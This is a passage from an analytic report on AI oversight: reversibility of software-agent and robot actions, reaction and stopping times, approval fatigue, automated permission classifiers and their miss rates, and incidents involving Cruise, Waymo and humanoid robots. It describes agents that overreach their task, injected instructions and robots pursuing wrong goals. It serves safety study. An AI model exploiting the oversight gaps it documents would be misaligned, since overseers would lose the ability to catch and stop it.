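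*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests whether a robot can recover from a given situation. It saves the complete state of a simulated world, including speeds and points of contact, tries various ways of recovering, and then restores the saved state. Shaik and Venkataraman note that this is possible only in simulation. A real robot has to judge from what it can perceive, and current models may do this badly. When they showed camera images to a vision-language model and asked whether the robot could still recover, it scored 0.52 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features scored above 0.95, so those features contained the information, but the classifier did not transfer to very different tasks.

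Rolling back a robot's movement may not undo its effects on the objects around it. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts trouble, moves the arm back to an earlier saved position and lets the vision-language-action (VLA) model try again. The system reduced hazards such as collisions and dropped objects by roughly 70%. But it restores only the arm, so if the gripper has already knocked over a glass, the glass stays where it fell.

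The guarantee is also missing in some digital cases, because a backup restores only what the operator controls. A sandbox can reveal that an email is about to go to the wrong person, but once the email is sent, restoring the sender's mailbox changes nothing for the recipient. If a bank restored last night's database after a transfer, the money would still be in an account at another bank. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that evidence on recovery often comes from settings that researchers can reset, while a short command to a live service may affect a bank or a hospital.

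Some physical changes are easy to undo. If a robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf, its camera may have recorded where the cup was, it can carry the cup back by itself, and probably nobody has gone looking for it yet. *Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (2026) describes an established research task in which an agent returns the objects in a room to positions and states it saw earlier. A photograph is a very incomplete record of a room, but the cup doesn't have to go back to exactly the same spot. Software doesn't always need an exact match either. Waghmare and Sufi counted a Git project as restored if certain parts matched, and ignored some of its internal logs.

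So "physical" is a poor stand-in for "irreversible", but the argument keeps some force. A software operator can back up everything inside a system without knowing which file will matter. A recording of a room shows where a vase stood, but it can't repair the vase once it breaks. Shaik and Venkataraman's tests include spilled grains, bent wire, torn cloth and burnt-out motors, and even a perfect record would restore none of them. Robot operators therefore lack a precaution that is available to software operators. This difference largely disappears when software operators haven't made a backup or when an action's effects have spread outside their system.

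Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is available to undo it. Shaik and Venkataraman count an object that has fallen off a table as lost because the robot arm can't reach it, but a person in the room could pick it up in seconds. At night in an unstaffed warehouse, the fall can be undone only if the robot itself can reach the object.

### Reversibility and severity side by side

Waghmare and Sufi put physical changes in R3 by default, which is cautious but puts the misplaced cup in the same class as a flooded kitchen. Applying their recovery conditions to each case gives a finer classification. The severity ratings in the table are rough judgements for typical cases.

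| Setting | Action | Reversibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Drafts a letter with a wrong date, which the user spots before sending | R1: correct the draft | Trivial |
| Chat model | Recommends a harmful dose, which the reader takes | R4 if the injury lasts | Very high |
| Software agent | Rewrites a private file that has a saved earlier version | R1, if nobody has edited it since | Low |
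| Software agent | Locks a doctor out of patient records | R3: an administrator has to restore access | High while it lasts |
| Software agent | Publishes a post with a spelling mistake | R4: people have read it | Trivial |
| Software agent | Emails a list of patients to a stranger | R4: the stranger has it | High |
| Robot | Puts a cup on the wrong shelf | R1: carry it back | Trivial |
| Robot | Drops an unbroken cup beyond its own reach | R3: a person has to pick it up | Trivial |
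| Robot | Breaks an ordinary mug | R2: buy another | Low |
| Robot | Throws away a patient's pills | R3: a pharmacy has to replace them | High if the patient misses a dose |
| Robot | Crushes a person's hand | R4 | Very high |

All three settings have both an R4 entry and a trivial one. The spelling mistake hardly matters, even though it is irreversible. The lockout is reversible but could contribute to a death, because restoring the doctor's access doesn't reverse what happened to patients in the meantime. For harm like this, the time until recovery matters more than whether recovery is possible.

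A court can award damages for the crushed hand, but few people would accept money as equivalent to a hand, so R2 doesn't apply.

Most tasks involve several steps, and one bad step can determine the outcome. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a recovery plan from 0 to 1. A step with an exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensable step loses points for whatever compensation can't replace, and an irreversible step scores 0. The plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the scores were averaged, a plan with nine harmless edits and one leaked document would still score high.

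### How design makes actions easier to undo

Better planning can't remove the effect of an irreversible step once an agent has taken it. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only changing the tools or workflow reduces the harm, for example by adding a cancel function to a booking service or leaving irreversible steps until the end.

A cruder approach is to block any action that has no good way back. Kang and colleagues tried this on customer-service tasks with six models in three domains, refusing any action that scored below 0.8. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but in retail tasks one stronger model's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure completed tasks and don't count the harm avoided. One plausible reason for the losses is that customers often want something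 irreversible.

For software, the simplest measure is to delay the irreversible part. An agent's "delete" command can move a file to a holding folder that the system empties a month later. Until then the file can be restored, provided that the agent can't empty the folder itself. Similarly, holding an email on the server for ten minutes allows it to be cancelled before anyone outside sees it.

Snapshots taken before an action are more general. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's environment and working context, and keeps a memory of failed attempts for the agent to take into account. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call rollback the rarest capability.

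Snapshots also cover fewer actions than one might hope. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and found 59 cases in which an agent added text to a file. Only 15 met their conditions for a private snapshot, though all 15 files were restored exactly in simulation. One of the 15 was in an ordinary run, so snapshots would have removed one of 1,904 approval requests. The other 14 were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions, which is a reason not to skip approval merely because an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi also recommend that the system confirm the snapshot before the agent acts, and keep the action's original classification if the snapshot fails.

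A robot's equivalent of a holding folder is a crate. A tidying robot could put everything it would otherwise throw away into a crate that someone checks once a week, so the patient's pills would still be there that evening. A crate costs little, and this arrangement protects even against a wrong goal that nobody anticipated, because a person sees the items before they leave the house.

Materials can also make a robot's mistakes easier to undo. In Shaik and Venkataraman's simulated table experiment, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the target moved closer to the table's edge. When they added a soft shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but the share of unrecoverable runs fell to zero. In other tests, springy wire and cloth with reinforced seams also reduced lasting damage without improving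 the robot's behaviour.

Padding on a robot arm and plastic cups in the kitchen reduce the damage a robot's mistakes can do. Padding may not be enough when the robot touches people, so a developer can have it practise on dummies first. If it has learned to pull on a sleeve even when an arm is in the way, it could break a dummy's wrist during practice instead of a patient's later.

Retries help little when the robot has the wrong goal. Lou and colleagues warn that a failure that happens the same way every time may repeat even after the arm returns to a safe position. Practice on dummies also reveals a wrong goal only if the dummy triggers it. If the trigger is something only living patients provide, such as movement or speech, the robot could pass every rehearsal.

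## How to judge whether anyone could step in

A crate or a soft shelf limits the damage once a robot has done the wrong thing. Someone may also be able to stop the robot before it does harm, if there is enough time. They have to notice that something is wrong, decide to act and send a signal, usually by pressing a button. The robot then needs time to come to rest.

### Racing a robot hand

Let *t*ᵣ be the reaction time, which covers noticing, deciding and signalling, and let *t*ₛ be the stopping time. A robot hand moving at speed *v* keeps that speed until the signal arrives. If it then slows evenly, it averages half that speed until it stops, so the total distance it travels is

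d = v·tᵣ + ½·v·tₛ

Suppose a robot's hand moves at 2 m/s, a person needs 0.7 s to press stop, and the hand then slows steadily to a halt over 0.3 s. The hand travels 1.4 m before the person presses stop and 0.3 m afterwards, for a total of 1.7 m. An automatic stop that reacts in 0.05 s cuts the total to 0.4 m.

These are realistic values. The UR10e, an industrial arm, has a reach of 1.3 m and a base joint that turns at up to 120 degrees a second, according to Universal Robots' *UR10e Specification*, so at full stretch its tip can move at about 2.7 m/s. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) asked nine men to hit a stop button whenever an arm overshot its target. The men took about 0.4 s when the arm moved at 0.15 m/s and 0.25 s when it moved at 0.45 m/s, probably because a faster overshoot is easier to see.

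But those men had practised and were waiting for the overshoot. Helander and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people pressed a button to raise an arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 s on average to press stop, and someone two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 s. So 0.7 s is a fair guess for a person who is watching with the button at hand.

| Who or what stops the hand | Reaction time | Speed of the hand | Distance travelled |
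|---|---|---|---|
| A person who is watching | 0.7 s | 2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| A person who is slow to react | 1.42 s | 2 m/s | 3.1 m |
| An automatic stop | 0.05 s | 2 m/s | 0.4 m |
| A person who is watching | 0.7 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.2 m |
| A person who is slow to react | 1.42 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.4 m |

Each row allows 0.3 s for stopping. Slowing the robot's hand to 0.25 m/s protects people about as well as an automatic stop does at full speed, even if the person reacts slowly. A 1986 American standard set that speed as the upper limit for a robot's slow mode. Helander and colleagues called the limit arbitrary, since someone teaching a robot its movements may have their face 20 to 30 cm from it, and at that speed the hand moves 36 cm when the person reacts slowly.

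Unless the stop button is across the room, most of this time goes on noticing the problem and deciding to act rather than on pressing the button. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) reports average times of 0.11 to 0.17 s for moving a hand to a stop button on a portable control unit, depending on the button's size and position.

The calculation also assumes the brakes work. For users who want to allow for a single failure, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* advises adding half a second to the stopping time and assuming that each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical end stop.

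The robot's own model may react no faster than a person. Many vision-language-action models generate a batch of motor commands from one image and don't use a new image until the batch is finished. If a batch holds 25 commands and the motors carry out 50 a second, the robot acts on an old image for half a second. At 2 m/s it moves a metre in that time, so an emergency stop needs a separate sensor that can interrupt the batch.

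### Why a wrong goal is hard to notice

In these experiments the arm did something visibly odd, but a robot with a wrong goal moves smoothly and competently. A robot hand about to drop a patient's pills in the bin may look just like one about to put them in a drawer until it is half a metre from the bin. At 2 m/s, an observer then has a quarter of a second to step in, which is too little for almost anyone. At 0.25 m/s, they have two seconds, which is enough if they are paying attention and know where the pills belong.

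Even an attentive person has good reason to hesitate. Helander and colleagues model the decision with signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells a real signal from noise. Suppose a share *p* of movements are dangerous, and let *g* be how much it matters to decide correctly about a safe movement, relative to a dangerous one. The best policy is to press stop only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one:

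β = g·(1 − p)/p

Suppose one movement in a thousand is dangerous, and a correct decision matters a hundred times as much when the movement is dangerous. Then *p* = 0.001, *g* = 0.01 and β is about 10, so the observer should let mildly suspicious movements pass. If a manager complains about every needless stop, *g* may rise to 0.1 and β to about 100. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can lead observers to set the threshold too high. Even a sensible observer is therefore likely to miss a rare error, and it is worth reducing the consequences of false alarms.

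### When stopping does harm

Machine safety standards define three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brakes, but leaves the power on so the machine can hold its position. On arms from Universal Robots, the emergency stop is category 1 and the protective stop, which safety sensors can trigger, is category 2.

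An electric arm bolted to the floor can usually make any of these stops without hurting anyone, but stopping other machines can be dangerous. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the American workplace safety regulator, warns that a hydraulic arm may drop on a worker if it loses pressure. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a drone that cuts its motors falls on whatever is below.

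A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), though their makers know of no serious injuries or deaths. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics.

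To stop safely, a self-driving car has to find a gap and pull over, and a humanoid robot has to put down what it is carrying and crouch. These manoeuvres take skill, so if the model in control has learned a wrong goal, the operator may have to rely on that same model to carry them out. Designers can give the job to a separate controller, though this is easier for keeping a robot upright than for steering a car through traffic. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), a trade article on industrial robots, recommends defining approved exit states in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when someone withdraws its authorisation.

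Standards don't yet cover this well. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, notes in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* for machines that need active control to stay upright. It is at the committee draft stage, and Mint reports that publication is expected by mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO refers makers of household and other non-industrial robots to separate standards, so even the finished document won't settle whether a humanoid is safe in a patient's bedroom.

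### Safeguards that ignore the goal

Robots often act too fast for a person to review the action first. But they can have automatic safeguards that react faster than a person and don't depend on understanding the robot's goal.

ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, takes two main approaches. One is to limit the force and pressure of accidental contact to levels that people can tolerate, as *The future of robotic disassembly* describes. The other is to stop the robot before contact. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a simplified formula for the smallest safe separation between robot and person:

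S = (vᵣ + vₕ)·tᵣ + (vᵣ/2 + vₕ)·tₛ + margins

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₕ are the speeds at which the robot and the person approach each other, *t*ᵣ is the reaction time of the sensor and control system, and *t*ₛ is again the stopping time. The margins allow for an outstretched arm and measurement errors. If the person stands still, the formula gives the same 0.4 m as before, plus margins. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the distance rises to 0.96 m, because the person also keeps moving while the robot reacts and brakes.

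*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional safety standards require engineers to include validated worst-case times in this calculation. If camera software usually responds in 0.05 s but sometimes takes 0.5 s, the separation in the walking example has to be about 2.6 m. An operator can also start from the space available and limit the arm's stopping time and distance to fit it. Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021) describes a setting for these limits, which makes the arm slow down whenever it would otherwise exceed them.

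These safeguards catch a wrong goal only when it leads to a forceful or badly placed movement.

| What the robot does in pursuit of a wrong goal | What the safeguards do |
|---|---|
| Swings its arm through a space where someone is standing | Stop the arm or limit the blow |
| Pulls on a sleeve with a patient's arm in the way | Stop the pull if it exceeds the force limit |
| Moves a knife slowly towards someone | Stop it only if someone has set the limits with a blade in mind |
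| Gently hands a patient the wrong pills | Nothing |
| Drops a week's pills in the bin | Nothing |
| Puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove | Nothing |

A force that is safe with a padded gripper can be dangerous with a blade. OSHA similarly warns that robots with payloads as low as 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications.

Robots' actions are reviewed, but the review covers how they move, not what they are trying to do. Software has similar limits. An agent with read-only access can't delete a file, and an agent with a spending cap can't empty an account, whatever their goals. But a £500 cap doesn't prevent a £400 payment to the wrong person.

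### How people review software agents

Software can usually wait, so an operator can require a person's approval before an action instead of relying on someone to stop it in time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

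The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because Claude did the classifying and manual checks showed that it sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none. A person in the loop doesn't necessarily approve each action beforehand. Involvement fell where the work was harder to follow, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

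People also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work, and argues that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters.

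This makes sense for code that someone will test before releasing it, but a deletion can be over in seconds, before anyone can stop it. In early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, which is a long time to read along. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions don't show that people were catching dangerous actions.

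The way people use Claude Code has since changed. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In those sessions, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) does the checking that the user used to do.

### How well people catch errors

Anthropic based the change partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat.

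People caught few of the classifier's mistakes. They refused six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts its users less. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, so developers at work may be more careful. Real users approve 97% of permission requests, but this proves little about how carefully they check, because most requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though a plan may be easier to judge than a single command, and people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

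Other research suggests that approval is a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond the assigned task. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than case-by-case approval or review by a model. Summarising the study in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) add that people explicitly approved most of the excessive actions as they came up.

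User review fails partly because of fatigue, but also because people often can't tell from a request what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more broadly that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Whether it is harmful to move pills into a bin depends on whether they are out of date.

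Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making it clearer which actions can be reversed, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be approving out of tiredness.

Automated review has a similar gap. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, but an agent with a wrong goal may need only ordinary ones. An agent asked to tidy a shared folder, for example, might delete a file with no obvious place in it. The deletion fits the task, so to block it the classifier would have to check that no other copy exists. The classifier also misses some deliberate attacks. When the safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

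Drivers who supervise an automated car face a similar problem. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* explains that their attention drifts, so they have to rebuild their picture of the road when the car prompts them to take over. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a mean reaction time of 3.12 s in a simulator study of 30 drivers. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average of 2.72 s from earlier research. In that paper's tests with real vehicles, two cars warned the driver only 0.56 s and 0.47 s before leaving their lane. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 m in 2.72 s, but only 13 to 16 m between these warnings and leaving its lane.

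These times measure how quickly drivers respond to a warning, not whether they would notice an error without one. A car warns the driver when it detects that it is reaching the limits of what it can do. A car that competently pursues a wrong goal may not be near those limits, so it may give no warning.

### What is different about a body

A person standing next to a fast robot can't react in time to stop it, and neither can a person watching an agent that runs without approvals. Requiring approval gives people time to think about each command, but agents work so quickly that the requests pile up and people stop reading them.

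Robots can ask for approval too. The robot in the bedroom could leave the pills on the nightstand and ask whether to throw them away. It would lose a few minutes, as a software agent does when it waits for permission to delete a file. Many household tasks have moments like this, when nothing is moving and nobody depends on the robot, so a person can review the decision before the robot acts.

Once something is in motion, a robot may have no safe way to pause while someone decides what to do. If a patient slips while a robot is helping them out of bed, letting go may cause a fall, and holding on may injure an arm. The time available to step in depends on gravity, traffic or the patient, not on the operator. Software sometimes faces deadlines too, for example when an agent manages a failing server or trades in a moving market, but its operator can often suspend the process and leave the data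 as they are.

Anyone judging a deployment can mark the points in the task where the machine could pause indefinitely without making anyone worse off. Decisions that need a person's approval belong at those points. Between them, the machine needs a way to reach a safe state that doesn't depend on a person noticing in time or on the model that may have the wrong goal. If nobody can design one, slowing the robot down or keeping people out of its reach may be the only protection.

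## What robot accidents show so far

A manoeuvre meant to bring a machine to a safe state can itself cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. From the outside, the car appears to have followed a wrong goal, as do the humanoid robots that kick people in several videos from 2026. Judging such cases requires knowing what determined the movement and what the machine's software had detected.

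| Incident | What chose the movement | Was the goal wrong? | Harm | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, San Francisco, October 2023 | Driving software, partly learned | No, the software failed to detect a person under the car | Severe injuries | Cruise took its fleet off the road |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, 2025–26 | Driving software | Arguably, but engineers had designed the goal | No injuries reported | A software update, followed by more violations |
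| Waymo car enters a flooded road, April 2026 | Driving software | Unclear | The car was empty | Restrictions on the whole fleet the same day |
| Humanoid kicks a girl, Xiangyang, November 2025 | A person with a remote control | No, the operator made a mistake | Four lost teeth | No change reported |
| Humanoid knocks over an elderly spectator, Chengdu, February 2026 | A preset path, which the robot left | No sign of it | Bruising | No change reported |
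| Humanoid kicks a boy, Ürümqi, June 2026 | Reportedly a person with a remote control | No sign of it | Pain, but no lasting injury reported | The shows went on |
| Humanoid kicks its developer's controller, Shaoxing, September 2026 | Apparently a preset routine | No sign of it | None | No change reported |

None of these incidents is a clear case of a learned policy competently pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, though the school bus violations come closest.

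### The Cruise crash

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline based on their report. At about 9:30 p.m., a woman crossed in front of the Cruise car against the signal. Oncoming traffic stopped her in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and sent her into the Cruise car's path.

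The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped again seven seconds later, and she survived.

The car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Its software sent the braking command about half a second too late. An automatic stop can react within a few hundredths of a second, but only after the danger has been detected. The software had tracked the woman into the next lane and predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it wasn't designed to account for a collision between them.

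Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, because another vehicle may run into a car that is blocking a lane. The industry calls the stable stop after pulling over a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the definition doesn't require the risk to be minimal. But when a person is under the car, any further movement adds to the injuries. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over is usually right. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors Exponent found: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

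This crash was closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralisation, because the software didn't recognise that someone was under the car. A camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Engineers had also built in the pullover deliberately, so training didn't produce that goal by accident. The argument for goal misgeneralisation is that "get out of the traffic" and "keep people safe" require the same manoeuvre in almost every crash, but not in this one. That argument would be much stronger if the software had registered a trapped person and pulled over anyway. Engineers could test whether it would do so by giving it the correct information in a simulator.

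Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. Koopman concludes that developers also need to look for situations where a system works as built but is still inadequate.

The simplest remedy is for the car to wait for remote confirmation before moving again after a collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that this could have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. A rule to wait only after hitting a pedestrian might have failed, because the software had lost track of her. A rule to wait after any collision wouldn't depend on the software classifying the collision correctly, though it would leave some cars blocking a lane after a harmless scrape.

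A cruder safeguard eventually stopped the car, though the software still hadn't recognised that anyone was there. The woman's body resisted the movement, a wheel spun, and the slip put the car into a mode in which it slows to a halt. Without this, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Cruise could have corrected the problem sooner. Its remote staff, who were contractors, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its own crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise stopped its public robotaxi service for an extended period and cut 24% of its workforce.

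### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Typically a car slowed or stopped, then moved off too early. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 such violations. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

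*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that its software includes features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be in the bus's way and make it drive on "in order to cease impeding the other vehicle".

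This resembles a wrong goal more than anything in the Cruise crash does. The cars could detect a school bus and stop for it, but they drove on to get out of the way. However, Waymo had deliberately given them that aim, so this was at least partly a design error. The software either wrongly classified the car as being in the way or gave too much priority to moving it. Waymo's explanation leaves unclear whether a learned model made that classification. The failure still had the practical features of a misgeneralised goal, because the cars carried out the wrong action smoothly and repeated it in another city when the same situation arose.

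The error took a long time to correct, and the first correction apparently didn't fully fix it. NHTSA, in the table below, is the American road safety regulator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the first affected version of its software |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo updates the software |
| Later in November 2025 | The Austin district reports five more violations after the claimed fix |
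| 10 December 2025 | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The Austin district's count reaches 24 |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix worked |

These dates come from the regulators and from press reports, including Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) and Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it covered roughly 25 million miles in the 89 days between the first affected release and the update. Software recalls for driverless cars don't require a garage visit, so the delay came from the time it took to notice the pattern and find a correction that worked.

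Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the November update meant to fix the problem. Waymo says it has made significant improvements since then and has received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if later changes fixed the problem after the November update failed to.

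At least one of the later violations had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the American transport accident investigator NTSB, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Waiting for a person would probably have helped after the Cruise crash, but here the car did wait and the person gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the same bus, so the driverless car's error wasn't unusual by local standards.

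Nobody has reported an injury from these violations, but that is limited evidence of safety. If each illegal pass had a 15% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of 19 passes without an injury. The real risk is probably far lower, since Waymo says the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout, but it would take many more passes to show this from the record alone.

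Waymo dealt much faster with a problem on flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car met an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit and failed to stop completely. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, Waymo tightened its weather controls and changed its maps the same day, and all 3,791 affected vehicles got an interim update. Restricting where a system operates loses the company some business, but it can start before anyone understands the fault or fixes it. The Austin district asked for a similar restriction, which would have kept Waymo off the roads near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and was still asking in January 2026.

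### Humanoid robots that kicked people

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a park in Ürümqi, Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the stomach. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) that the park's manager was operating the robot and that there was no barrier around it. 林 attributes the claim about the manager to the boy's parent, who was in a dispute with the park (*新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*). The claim is still plausible, because operators commonly run such shows by remote control.

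*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report from the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), cites a manager at another amusement park who said that someone with no experience can easily learn to operate a show robot with a handset. In other shows the robots follow a script. *2026 Year of the Horse*, a forum thread that reposts a Global Times article, describes robots made by Unitree that performed pre-programmed routines while onboard software corrected their balance. In both cases, a person or a script determines whether the robot kicks, though software may control how it keeps its balance afterwards.

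The boy's parent later said he was all right. The park posted a video of the robot wearing an apology note that blamed its martial arts teacher. The park also advertised performances all day.

Press accounts disagree about the second well-known kick. On 7 September 2026, in Shaoxing, a humanoid robot kicked the remote control out of the hand of its developer, who dodged another kick and was unhurt. The robot then bowed. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) reports that the developer had started the robot's program a few seconds earlier, and Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina* describes a radio-controlled machine running preset movement sequences. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from a Russian state broadcaster, says the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the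 control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. But Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* says the developers had not announced a cause.

Most likely, the robot was performing a routine and either the developer was standing too close or the robot had drifted or turned from its expected position. The bow fits this explanation because martial arts routines end with one. A wrong goal could have caused the kick only if a learned policy had selected it, and none of these accounts describes such a policy.

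An earlier kick involved more AI, but the robot still didn't choose the movement. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) summarises a test in which a Unitree robot kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements, which software translated into motor commands. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* describes a customer in a Russian electronics shop pushing a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements. Someone may have been controlling it remotely, so this incident doesn't establish a learned response either.

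The worst injury, which received the least attention at first, happened in November 2025, when a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and mishandled the robot, and a museum official said the operator was still in training. 中国新闻周刊 also reports the accident in Chengdu, where there was also no barrier and a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path and knocked over an elderly person in the front row.

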